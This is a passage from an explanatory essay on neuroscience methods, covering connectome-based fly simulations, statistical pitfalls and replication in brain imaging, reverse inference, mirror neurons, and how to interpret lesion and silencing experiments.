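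The model's errors are informative too. A neuron called Phantom inhibits other neurons, yet activating it makes a real fly extend its proboscis, possibly by silencing a second neuron that normally suppresses the response. This can't happen in the model because the second neuron is already silent. Another error involved a neuron called Usnea, which seems to depend on the kind of slow chemical signal that also led to wrong predictions in the worm. The results also depend on assumptions about which chemicals excite neurons and which inhibit them. When the researchers treated the chemical glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

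Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate, and say its precise timing may be wrong. Their 91% figure therefore covers mostly yes-or-no questions about two short reflexes. It doesn't cover how a fly walks, courts or learns, or why a hungry fly responds to sugar more readily than a full one. But for those two reflexes, the model does fairly well on prediction, control and mechanism, and most of its success comes from the wiring.

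### Training the model to see motion

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) found values for the numbers that a wiring map leaves out by training a simulated network to perform a task, instead of giving every neuron the same values. Their model of the parts of the fly's visual system that detect motion had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Neurons of the same type shared the same properties, so training had to find only 734 numbers, compared with well over a million without the map.

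Lappalainen and colleagues trained the model to work out from film clips how each part of the picture was moving. A second, small artificial network read the answer from the model neurons. It received only their activity at each instant, so it could not detect motion by itself, which requires comparing the present with the past. The training used no recordings from flies. They then compared the activity of the model neurons with the results of 26 earlier studies.

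One test was whether the models could predict if a neuron responds more to light becoming brighter or to light becoming dimmer. Experiments had established this preference for 32 types of neuron, and the typical response across the ten best trained models matched it for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that the cells known as T4 and T5 respond to motion in particular directions, and that the neurons providing their input do not.

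To find out what the training had contributed, the researchers kept the map and gave the other numbers random values. These models still predicted the preference for brightening or dimming well, but were poor at predicting which neurons respond to which direction of motion. Models trained with a rough map that showed only which types of neuron connect also made poor predictions. Predicting the responses to motion therefore required both the detailed wiring and the training.

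The training also required knowing that this part of the brain detects motion, which no wiring map shows and which neuroscientists had spent decades finding out. In Marr's terms, Lappalainen and colleagues started with the problem the system solves and used it, together with the wiring, to find out how the system solves it. This method works well when a circuit's purpose is already known. It would be much harder to apply to a region whose purpose is in dispute, because a network can learn to do almost any job.

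Even when the wiring and the task are both known, training can arrive at different values for the missing numbers, as it did across the 50 models that Lappalainen and colleagues trained. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied the general problem in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). They made an artificial "teacher" network to stand for a brain, and trained a "student" with the same wiring but different properties in its neurons and synapses. They found that the wiring is often not enough to determine the activity of a network that performs a given task.

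A map of the cells that hold a fish's eyes in place, for example, would show that they excite one another, but not whether this feedback is strong enough to keep the eyes still. A recording from a single cell could show whether it is. Similarly, *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises theoretical work in which recordings from a small group of neurons can identify which of the possible solutions is the real one. If this holds in real brains, researchers may not need to measure every synapse, but they will need some recordings as well as the map.

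Sebastian Seung, one of the leaders of FlyWire, is more optimistic about what maps can do. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, he calls the recent models the start of "an entirely new field". The fly results justify some of this optimism, since few people would have guessed that a model with identical neurons could identify the cells that trigger feeding. But both fly models succeeded with circuits that researchers already understood fairly well, which is also why the researchers could check the answers.

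### Giving a simulated brain a body

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had put a simulated fly brain into a simulated body. According to Futurism, the company's video shows a digital fly stretching its legs, rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote that viewers were seeing "a copy of a biological brain" that was making a body move.

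The brain was the model by Shiu, who now works for Eon. In an announcement quoted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, Eon claims that this model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". The figure probably comes from the screen of 106 neuron types. If so, the "motor behavior" was whether a fly lifted its proboscis, and always predicting "no" would have been 87% accurate.

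Eon's new contribution was the link between the brain and the body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company had published code for the brain model but not for this link, the part outsiders would most need to see. A fly's nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, controls its legs. The map behind Shiu's model covers only the brain, so its wiring cannot have turned the brain's activity into steps. Somebody also had to decide which neurons each simulated sensation should activate. In *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a blogger set out to reproduce part of what seems to be the same demonstration, having earlier put a similar project aside because working out these links felt overwhelming.

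Wissner-Gross also wrote that simulating a mouse is now a question "of scale, not of kind". This seems much too confident. The behaviours in the video are close to the feeding and cleaning reflexes that Shiu's model already covered, and learning shapes a mouse's brain far more than a fly's.

Two weeks later, another group presented a simulation that used the wiring of a roundworm to control the body of a fly. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that, with enough training, the combination walked realistically. Roundworms have no legs, so their wiring cannot explain how flies walk, and the training must have been mainly responsible. Eon's fly didn't necessarily walk for the same reason, but the result shows that realistic movement is weak evidence that a simulation works as the animal does.

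Better maps have since included the missing nerve cord. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports on a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, published in June 2026. The researchers concluded from it that local circuits near the relevant body parts control many behaviours, with no single command centre in the brain. If they are right, a simulation of the brain alone leaves out much of what controls a fly's movements. In September, the Janelia Research Campus, Google and their partners published a similar map of a male fly, with about 166,700 neurons, in *Cell*. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as covering every neuron in the brain and nerve cord of one animal.

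Within days, people had connected the male fly's wiring to video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly’s Brain* (2026) describes one project in which each frame of Doom stimulates the fly's sensory neurons, and the resulting activity works the controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells. In another project, the wiring controls Mario in Super Mario 64, and he jumps and keeps walking into walls.

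Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not run from sensation through the wiring to movement. In one, a fly plays Beat Saber, a game of hitting blocks in time to music. The demonstration's maker said the program had learned a single track and could not play others, so it makes little use of what the fly supposedly sees. Other projects attach a flexible, trainable program to the wiring, or let training change the simulated brain itself. Mineault enjoyed the results but wrote that in such cases "the connectome is beside the point".

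A more serious attempt comes from Janelia. At the Society for Neuroscience meeting in Washington in November 2026, Mason McGill, who had also worked on the motion-detecting model, presented a digital fly whose body is connected to a map that includes the nerve cord. The work has not yet been peer reviewed. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reports that the team linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and made similar links for thousands of bristles and other sensors. These links follow the anatomy, which leaves less room for guesswork than in Eon's fly. The team also used machine learning, as in the earlier model.

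When the researchers prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons that carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern like the one seen in living flies. Activating those neurons while the digital fly was walking forwards made it turn. This is better evidence than a realistic walk, because researchers can compare the activity of the neurons as well as the movement.

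| Simulation | What comes from the wiring | What comes from training or fitting | What people had to choose or build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues' fly brain | Which neurons respond and which matter | One constant | The neurons to stimulate and the assumed signs |
| Lappalainen and colleagues' visual system | The preference for brightening or dimming, and part of the response to motion | 734 numbers | The task |
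| Eon's fly | Activity within the brain | Unclear | The links from senses to brain and from brain to legs |
| Worm brain in a fly's body | Nothing specific to flies | The walking | The links between brain and body |
| Beat Saber fly | Very little | Playing one track | The links between game and neurons |
| Janelia's fly | The routes between brain, nerve cord and muscles | Not yet clear in detail | The digital body |

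Researchers could test how much the wiring map contributes to a simulated fly's walking by scrambling the map. They would keep each neuron's number of connections, change which neurons they lead to, and train the scrambled network in the same way. If the simulated fly still walked just as well, its walking would be little evidence about the real fly's wiring. If its steering neurons also behaved like a real fly's, the similarity would be due to the training or the body. But if only the true map reproduced those neurons' activity, the wiring would explain part of how a fly turns.

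## Brain imaging and neural recording

A wiring map shows which neurons could affect one another, but not what they do while an animal behaves. To learn that, researchers record or image the brain during a task and look for activity that changes with the behaviour. They can seldom do much more in healthy people, because nobody has a complete human wiring map and surgeons don't open skulls just for research. Many popular claims about what parts of the human brain do are therefore based on correlations.

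If a brain region becomes active whenever a woman reaches for her cup, the activity might help to move her arm. It might also be a response to seeing and feeling her hand move, or result from something that accompanies the movement, such as attention to the cup. Timing can rule out some of these possibilities. Activity that starts before her arm moves can't be a response to feeling it move, though it could still be a copy of a command from elsewhere in the brain.

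A correlation between activity in a brain region and a behaviour can be useful even if nobody knows its cause. If it holds up in new data, it shows that the region carries information about the behaviour, which may be enough to predict what someone will do. It also suggests where to intervene. But the correlation has to be real, and brain-imaging researchers have often had trouble establishing that.

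### The dead salmon and other false positives

A scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and researchers usually test each one separately for activity that follows the task. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* puts the number of tests in a typical experiment at more than 100,000. Early studies often counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001, which happens by chance for one in a thousand inactive voxels. With 100,000 voxels, about 100 would look active even if the task had no effect on the brain.

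In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues used a dead salmon to show how brain imaging can produce false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how they put the fish in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis of the time found 16 voxels, out of 8,064, that seemed to respond to the photographs. None remained when Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

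The simplest correction divides the acceptable risk of error by the number of tests. With 100,000 voxels, each voxel needs a p-value below 0.05/100,000, or 0.0000005. The salmon is a good argument only against uncorrected results, but these were common. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites an earlier count in which 41% of 241 studies published between 2007 and 2012 reported no formal correction.

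Some of the corrections were also faulty. In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) took scans of 499 healthy people at rest and analysed them as if the people had been doing a task. Any activity that seemed to follow this imaginary task was almost certainly a false positive. They ran 3 million such analyses with the most widely used software, using settings that should have produced a false positive in only 5% of them.

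When the software tested voxels one at a time, it produced fewer false positives than that. When it looked for clusters, meaning groups of neighbouring active voxels too large to be due to chance, the rate was much higher, up to 70%. The formulas for clusters assumed that the similarity between voxels falls off faster with distance than it does in real scans, so chance alone produces larger clusters than the formulas allow for. A permutation test, which estimates the size of chance clusters by reshuffling the data, did better.

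*Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, a reply to this work, argues that the cluster method fails only when researchers use a lenient threshold to decide which voxels can belong to a cluster. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, agreed that a lenient threshold of 0.01 was the main problem, but found that the standard methods still performed poorly at 0.001 with scans from one of their three sites.

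The press overstated the damage. The original paper had said that the results cast doubt on the validity of some 40,000 studies. As Discover reported, Nichols later explained that this was roughly the number of imaging studies in existence, not the number in doubt. Eklund and colleagues estimated in 2018 that at least 10% of 23,000 published studies had used the lenient threshold. Those 2,300 or so studies had a higher risk of false positives, but many of their findings may still be true.

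### Seventy analyses of the same scans

Even with valid statistics, researchers would not all agree, because they also have to decide how to allow for head movements, how much to smooth the images and how to model the task. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making decisions about risky gambles. The teams had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses about whether activity in a certain brain region would follow a certain feature of the task, such as the size of a possible gain.

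No two teams analysed the scans in the same way. Of the 70 teams, 59 reported a significant result for one hypothesis, while only four did so for each of three others. For each of the remaining five, between 15 and 26 teams reported a significant result, so one team's finding gave little indication of what another would find.

The teams agreed more about brain activity than these verdicts suggest, since many of them had very similar maps before they applied a cut-off for significance. When the organisers combined the maps, they found active voxels for eight of the nine hypotheses, though not always in the predicted region. But applying the same cut-off and regional boundaries to every team's map did not remove the disagreement. Seven teams had maps that were close to the reverse of the majority's for two of the hypotheses, and at least four of these teams had made the mistake of not separating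 the effect of the gain from the general effect of doing the task.

The organisers also let researchers bet on how many teams would find each result. Researchers who had not taken part in the analysis predicted that, for each of the nine hypotheses, at least 48% of teams would find support. The true figure was 37% or less for eight of them. Team members were also too optimistic. Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, have since published the results of 24 typical methods of analysis on scans of 1,080 people. They describe the root causes of differences between analyses as an open question.

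### Explaining differences between people

Many imaging studies ask why people differ, for example whether people with more activity in some region are more anxious. In 2009, Edward Vul and colleagues noticed that studies of emotion and personality often reported correlations above 0.8. This seemed too high, because unreliable measurements limit how strong a correlation can appear:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the scan × reliability of the questionnaire)

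Reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same people. If it is 0.7 for the scan and 0.8 for the questionnaire, even a perfect relationship should produce a correlation of only about 0.75.

Vul and colleagues surveyed researchers about how they had calculated the results in 55 articles. In more than half of the articles, the researchers had selected the voxels that correlated most strongly with the questionnaire and then reported the average correlation in those same voxels. In a study of 16 people, a voxel's correlation must be at least 0.74 to pass a significance threshold of 0.001, so the average for the selected voxels must also be at least 0.74, even if the true correlation is 0.2 or zero. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the voxels with half of the data and measuring the correlation in the other half. If a study properly corrects for multiple tests, the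 selected voxels may still be evidence of some relationship, even when the reported correlation is inflated.

Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, measured how large such correlations are, using data on about 50,000 people from three projects. In 3,928 children aged nine or ten whose scans met a strict standard, they correlated the thickness of the cortex, and how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together at rest, with 41 measures that included cognitive ability and mental health. The median size of the correlations, whether positive or negative, was 0.01. Only 1% were larger than 0.06, and the largest that held up in a separate group of children was 0.16.

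Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance it accounts for. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1%, and a correlation of 0.16 for 2.6%. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 15 points, guessing the average score for every child will typically be wrong by 15 points. Using a brain measurement that correlates 0.1 with the score to adjust each guess reduces the typical error to 14.9 points.

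The median imaging study has about 25 participants. At that size, according to Marek and colleagues, chance can shift a correlation by as much as 0.52 in either direction. A correlation must reach about 0.40 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so if the true figure is 0.16 or less, every significant result will be at least two and a half times the true figure. Stricter correction, which removed the false positives in the salmon scan, makes this exaggeration worse because only the largest correlations pass. Attempts to repeat a significant result succeeded about 5% of the time in samples of fewer than 500, and 25% of the time with almost 2,000 children.

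These results don't show that the brain matters little to behaviour. Nearly everyone needs the visual cortex to see, but its thickness might be a very poor guide to how well one person sees compared with another. The results are mainly evidence against using a single brain feature to explain why one person is cleverer or more anxious than another. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* recommends similar caution about personality, but does not claim that personality and the brain are unrelated.

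### How imaging studies can do better

Marek and colleagues recommend comparing people with themselves whenever possible, for example by scanning them before and after a treatment, because stable differences between people then matter much less. They also defend small studies that map what brains have in common. Averaging scans of 25 people shows accurately how the human brain is typically organised, and repeated scans can produce a precise map of one person's brain.

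Brain activity changes more when people do a task than when they rest, which makes it easier to find the regions involved. Task scans have been less useful for explaining why people differ. Marek and colleagues correlated activity during a range of tasks with 39 measures of behaviour, and the correlations were about as small as those from resting scans.

Better measurement would help only to a limited extent. The children's resting scans had a reliability of 0.48 and the cognitive tests had a reliability of 0.90, so by the formula above, even a perfect relationship would have appeared as a correlation of 0.66. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.16 by 0.66 gives a rough estimate of 0.24 with perfect measurements, which is about 6% of the variance instead of 2.6%.

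Combining many brain features in one prediction has helped more. Marek and colleagues used patterns across the whole brain to predict children's crystallised intelligence, which is mostly acquired knowledge such as vocabulary. Their predictions correlated 0.39 with the actual scores of children whose data they had not used to build the model, accounting for about 15% of the variance. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) replied in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that studies combining many features do not always need thousands of people. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) showed in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* that better design can also help, for instance by recruiting people who differ more widely in whatever the researchers are studying.

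These replies are a good reason not to dismiss research on individual differences. But even with about 2,000 children, the weight of each feature in Marek and colleagues' models varied between samples. Such a model may predict a child's score fairly well without showing which connections the child uses to answer the questions.

### Inferring a mental process from an active region

An experimenter might frighten people in a scanner and see which regions become active. Commentators often reason in the opposite direction, and conclude from activity in one of those regions that someone was afraid. Russell Poldrack, an American psychologist, analysed this kind of argument, called reverse inference, in 2006. It is unreliable because most regions take part in many different processes. It can still provide some evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much:

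P(process | active) = P(active | process) × P(process) / P(active)

The left side is the probability that a task uses the process, given that the region is active. Suppose that 20% of tasks use the process. The region is active in 80% of those tasks and in 30% of the others. Out of 100 tasks:

| | Region active | Region not active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task uses the process | 16 | 4 | 20 |
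| Task does not use it | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The region is active in 40 tasks, and only 16 of these use the process. Seeing the activity therefore raises the probability that a task uses the process from 20% to 40%, so the process is still probably absent. This result depends heavily on how often the region is active in tasks that don't use the process. If that figure were 5% instead of 30%, the probability would rise to 80%.

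In 2011, an opinion article in the *New York Times* claimed that people literally love their iPhones. The evidence was that the sight or sound of a ringing phone activated the insula, a region the author associated with love and compassion. Poldrack and dozens of other neuroscientists wrote to the newspaper that the insula is active in as many as a third of all imaging studies. Reverse inference is more defensible as a source of ideas. A researcher who sees activity in the insula might reasonably wonder whether people are emotional about their phones, then test this by studying their behaviour.

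### Mirror neurons and empathy

Recordings from single cells are much more precise than scans, but researchers can misinterpret them in the same way. In the early 1990s, Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues in Parma discovered mirror neurons in the premotor cortex of macaques. These neurons fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees the action performed. As Eronen and Bringmann recount, the group proposed that a monkey understands an action "from within" by simulating it in its own motor system. Researchers have since used mirror neurons to explain imitation, autism, empathy and language acquisition.

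The recordings alone do not support such conclusions. One supporter of mirror neuron research, quoted by Eronen and Bringmann, accepts that a neuron that fires during grasping may have no important role in controlling the grasp. Macaques have mirror neurons but no language, so these cells alone can't explain language, though they could be part of an explanation.

The idea of mirror neurons is also harder to apply to people, because most of the human evidence comes from scanners. A voxel usually contains at least 100,000 neurons, and even in the relevant areas of a monkey's brain, only about a third are mirror neurons. A region that is active both when people act and when they watch others act could therefore contain one set of cells for acting and another for watching.

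Mirror neurons can also change what they respond to. In one study, monkeys repeatedly watched people use pliers or a stick, and by the end some of their mirror neurons fired at the sight of the tools. Perhaps the cells learn to link sights and actions that often occur together. If so, their firing might be a result of the monkey's experience rather than the source of its understanding.

In 2010, Roy Mukamel and colleagues recorded single neurons in patients with epilepsy and found some that responded both to performing an action and to seeing it. Researchers have also found mirror neurons in several species and brain regions, so their existence is not in much doubt. Eronen and Bringmann's description of the existence of a human mirror neuron system as "a wild hypothesis at best" therefore seems too harsh. But nobody has shown how neurons that respond to actions such as grasping would make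 someone feel sorry for a friend.

### Recording across the mouse brain

Until recently, neuroscientists mostly recorded single cells in the few regions they expected to matter for a task. They often found the signals they were looking for, but could not tell whether other regions carried the same signals. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of researchers in Europe and the United States, therefore recorded from nearly the whole mouse brain during one task (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025, *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*).

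Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice to turn a wheel to move a striped patch from the left or right of a screen to the centre. A correct turn earned a drop of water. Sometimes there was no patch, and the mouse could only guess based on which side had been more common lately. The mice were right 81% of the time overall and 59% when there was no patch. The researchers inserted 699 fine probes into the mice's brains and picked up signals from 621,733 possible neurons in 279 areas. They could cleanly separate the signals of 75,708 of these from those of their neighbours.

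Relatively few neurons, 0.5%, signalled which side a patch was on during the first tenth of a second after it appeared, once the researchers had allowed for the mouse's choice and expectations. Some of the others may not have done so because they respond to other parts of the visual field. The signals were strong after about 34 milliseconds in the part of the thalamus that receives input from the eyes, and after 42 milliseconds in the primary visual cortex. They reached parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after 100 milliseconds or more. Much of this matches the traditional picture, in which visual information passes through a series of specialised areas.

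In the tenth of a second before a mouse turned the wheel, 4% of neurons signalled the direction of the turn. These neurons were spread over the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. The researchers could work out how fast the wheel was turning from activity in 163 of the 201 regions they analysed. They could tell from activity in almost every region whether the mouse had received its reward, although much of that activity may have reflected licking.

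### What widespread signals mean for localisation

Meshulam and colleagues say that their data "rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems" is responsible for a given behaviour. This is true if it means that many parts of the brain carry information about a choice, but too strong if it means that all these parts help to make the choice. Meshulam and colleagues say they can't tell whether the different systems make different contributions, and note that in earlier studies, silencing some regions with choice signals hardly affected behaviour.

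Movement signals could spread through the brain for several reasons. The brain may send copies of its motor commands to sensory areas to help them account for the effects of the animal's own movements. Moving also changes what the animal sees and feels, and often makes it more alert. *Global change in brain state during spontaneous and forced walk in Drosophila* describes growing evidence that behaviour affects activity throughout the brain in animals from roundworms to mammals.

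A small group of neurons can control a behaviour even when much of the brain is active during it. In fruit flies, switching on a small, specific group of neurons can be enough to start courtship or egg-laying. But *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain* notes that movements such as walking often come with far more activity than is needed to trigger them. A recording of the whole brain would show all this activity without distinguishing the neurons that start the walk from those that only respond to it.

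The brain-wide map most weakens claims that a region is where an animal decides that rest mainly on researchers having recorded there and found a signal about the decision. It also makes reverse inference harder. Suppose the region in the earlier example were active in 70% of the tasks that do not use the process, because people move or become alert in most of them. Activity there would then raise the probability of the process only from 20% to 22%.

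The map also leaves much of the neurons' activity unexplained. In most regions, more than half of the neurons responded to some aspect of the task, but the task accounted for only a small part of their activity. The rest may relate to fidgeting or to processes that nobody measured. Meshulam and colleagues also used fairly simple analysis methods and warn that a region where they found no signal might still contain one.

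Claims that a function is localised in one part of the brain are more secure when they do not depend on recordings alone. The lesions that impaired barn owls' hearing for particular directions would still be good evidence about what the damaged area does, even if researchers later found signals about sound direction throughout the owl's brain.

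## Experiments and treatments that alter the brain

To find out whether a behaviour depends on some brain activity, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes. Krug, Salzman and Waddell (2015), in *Understanding the brain by controlling neural activity*, trace such interventions back to the nineteenth century, when researchers placed electrodes more or less at random to see what each part of the brain did. Researchers can now kill chosen cells with a toxin, silence them for a few hours with a drug, or use optogenetics to switch them on or off within milliseconds.

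Research on how monkeys see motion illustrates what altering the brain adds to correlation. Neurons in a visual area called MT fire most when things move in a particular direction. When a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is drifting and the motion is ambiguous, the firing of these neurons correlates weakly with its answer. The monkey may be relying on these neurons, but the correlation might instead come from feedback from higher areas, a possibility that *Cortical Mechanisms of Multisensory Linear Self-motion Perception* raises for similar signals.

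In 1990, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome passed a weak current through clusters of MT neurons that preferred the same direction of motion, and the monkeys chose that direction more often. Feedback from the monkey's decision can't explain this, because the current had changed the neurons' activity. *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity* lists similar successes, including experiments in which altering the responses of face-selective neurons made monkeys more likely to classify an object as a face.

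### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean

Researchers call a group of neurons "necessary" for a behaviour if silencing them stops it, and "sufficient" if activating them produces it. Yoshihara and Yoshihara want biologists to drop the phrase "necessary and sufficient" because it has a stricter meaning in logic. For example, four equal sides and four equal angles are necessary and sufficient for a polygon to be a square, because every square has them and every polygon that has them is a square. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of “necessity and sufficiency”*, reply that biologists use the words as shorthand for the results of two experiments, and that everyone understands that "sufficient" assumes the rest of the animal is present.

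They concede that the phrase is more ambiguous for a population of neurons. Activating a certain group of cells in the hypothalamus makes mice attack, and silencing the group stops attacks, but different cells within the group might produce the two effects.

Parts can also be "necessary" in very different ways, which Anderson and Sternberg illustrate with a car. A car won't run without petrol, but a full tank doesn't make it go faster than a half-full one, so they call petrol permissive. They call the accelerator instructive because pressing it harder makes the car go faster. Removing parts can't by itself distinguish these two roles.

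### A behaviour with two pathways

Suppose that a loud noise makes a mouse freeze, and that the noise activates two pathways in its brain, X and Y. The mouse freezes if either pathway is active. Five simple experiments would give these results:

| Experiment | Result | Tempting but wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Silence X | The mouse freezes as usual | X has nothing to do with freezing |
| Silence Y | The mouse freezes as usual | Y has nothing to do with freezing |
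| Silence both | The mouse doesn't freeze | Freezing needs X and Y to work together |
| Stimulate X | The mouse freezes | X is the only pathway for freezing |
| Stimulate Y | The mouse freezes | Y is the only pathway for freezing |

This is overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient for the same effect, so removing one may change nothing. The order of the experiments can also mislead. If a researcher destroyed X and saw no change, then destroyed Y and saw the effect disappear, they would be tempted to credit Y alone.

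Combining stimulation with silencing helps show whether a behaviour has more than one possible cause. If stimulating region X produces freezing, but animals still freeze without X, then something else must also be able to produce it. Researchers who can only silence regions have a harder task because they must silence them in combination. With 20 candidate regions, they would have 190 pairs to test, and if three regions could each produce the behaviour, they would have to test up to 1,140 sets of three.

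Even all five experiments would not show which pathway the mouse normally uses. If Y took over only when X failed, the results would be the same. To find out, someone would have to record from Y in an intact mouse.

Monkeys have a similar arrangement for moving their eyes. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, describe two regions, the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain, that each connect directly to the circuits that drive quick eye movements. Stimulating either region moves the eyes. Destroying one causes only a temporary impairment, while destroying both causes a lasting one.

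The two pathways therefore seemed to be independent. But when researchers numbed the superior colliculus with a local anaesthetic and then stimulated the frontal eye field, the eyes moved only about half the time, and their landing points varied unusually widely. Apparently, a monkey can do without the superior colliculus only after its brain has had time to adjust.

### When silencing and lesions disagree

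Many researchers prefer temporary silencing to lesions because it gives the brain no time to compensate. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, showed that this lack of time can also make the results misleading. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 0.7 seconds apart, to earn water. Earlier work had shown that rats could still do this after losing their motor cortex, each in its own style and without further practice. But when Otchy and colleagues used a drug to silence a much smaller part of the motor cortex in five trained rats, the rats' performance collapsed. The researchers later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days afterwards it pressed the lever as well as before.

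They investigated the reason in zebra finches, whose song circuits are better understood. A region called Nif sends excitatory signals to another region, HVC, which controls the timing of the song. When the researchers silenced Nif in five finches, the birds produced something like the babbling of young finches, or of adults that have lost HVC. The researchers permanently destroyed Nif in five other finches, which sang normally when they started singing again two days later.

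To see what happened in between, the researchers destroyed most of Nif on one side of the brain in four birds while recording from HVC. HVC's activity fell sharply, and some of the birds' first songs afterwards were badly degraded. HVC's activity between songs recovered within hours, and by the second day the songs were back to normal. Nif had therefore not stored the song. Silencing it had suddenly deprived HVC of its usual input, and HVC needed time to adjust. Otchy and colleagues suspect that HVC recovered because its neurons became easier to excite. This explanation worked in a computer simulation, but they could not exclude other mechanisms.

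Reardon (2015), in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, reported that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, was not surprised. He said that the brain operates on several time scales, so any one manipulation may show only part of the picture. Two of Otchy's co-authors, Wolff and Ölveczky (2018), later reviewed the assumptions behind such experiments in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*. They argue that interventions can help explain what different parts of a circuit do, but are hard to interpret when a function is spread over a large network. This difficulty may be another reason neuroscientists have had more success explaining the fly's compass than most of what mammals do.

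Lesions have the opposite weakness. If a lesion changes nothing, the region may never have mattered, or something else may have taken over its function. The preprint *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to tell these cases apart. The researchers trained 13 mice to detect faint visual patterns, then used light to silence the primary visual cortex on a third of the trials. The mice did much worse on those trials. Next, the researchers kept the light on throughout every session, and by the first full day the mice had largely recovered. When the researchers returned to silencing the cortex on a third of the trials, the mice soon failed on those trials again.

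The mice should have coped at the end if the visual cortex had only been providing background input that the rest of the brain had learned to do without. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally use the visual cortex for this task but can switch to a substitute. The constant light reduced activity in the cortex by only about three-quarters, so the mice might have been relying on the remaining activity. However, other mice recovered much of their ability after the researchers removed the region, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

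An intervention can also affect the wrong cells. Bell and Bultitude describe an experiment in which monkeys became bad at recognising objects after a researcher removed both the amygdala and the hippocampus, which seemed to show that these structures were needed for recognition. But he had damaged nearby cortex to reach them. When others destroyed the same structures with a toxin that spared this cortex and the passing nerve fibres, the monkeys recognised objects normally.

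*What can we learn from inactivation studies* notes that silencing too little of a region can also make it look less important than it is, because the surviving part can be enough for some aspects of a behaviour. The effects of even a perfectly aimed intervention may spread. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* reports that silencing one spot of cortex with light had mixed effects on neurons further away. In a simulation by Parker, exciting a cell that inhibits an output neuron made the output oscillate instead of falling, because the output neuron also affected the cells that drove it.

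### Whether interventions explain behaviour

Alex Gomez-Marin argues in *Causal Circuit Explanations of Behavior* that a researcher who avoids all these traps and correctly identifies neurons that can start and stop a behaviour still has not explained it. He quotes Peter Machamer, one of the founders of the mechanistic account, who wrote that "controlling is not explaining at all". Gomez-Marin thinks neuroscientists set out to understand the brain but settle for finding out what depends on what, and he calls it "at best, misleading" to say that a "necessary and sufficient" circuit explains a behaviour.

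Gomez-Marin wants neuroscientists to look for general principles of behaviour before they dissect circuits. He cites Richard Dawkins, who pointed out in 1976 that biologists had inferred the main principles of genetics from external evidence long before they seriously considered what a gene was made of. Gomez-Marin also thinks that causation in behaviour is often circular, which makes it a mistake to search for the neurons at the start of a causal chain.

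An interventionist would reply that finding out what depends on what is explaining, although a single on-off result explains very little. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* gives a basic interventionist test for brain damage. A lesion L is a cause of a symptom S if:

P(S | an experimenter produces L) > P(S | an experimenter prevents L)

In the two-pathway mouse, let L be damage to X and S be a failure to freeze. While Y works, the probability of S is 0 with or without L, so L fails the test. If Y is silent, L raises the probability of S from 0 to 1. An interventionist therefore has to ask what X does under different conditions, and in answering that she will learn that either pathway is enough to make the mouse freeze. This rule explains more than the fact that stimulating X causes freezing.

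Anderson and Sternberg similarly call tests of necessity and sufficiency a critical first step, not a solution. Without such tests, they say, researchers can waste years on correlations. For example, scientists studying the body clock spent a long time on genes and proteins that rose and fell with the time of day but were only outputs of the clock.

Gomez-Marin is right about many experiments that only switch a behaviour on and off. His objection is weaker when a theory predicts what an intervention will do. For example, the second bump of activity in the fly's compass was informative because theorists had predicted that the original bump would vanish.

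### The cells that hold a memory

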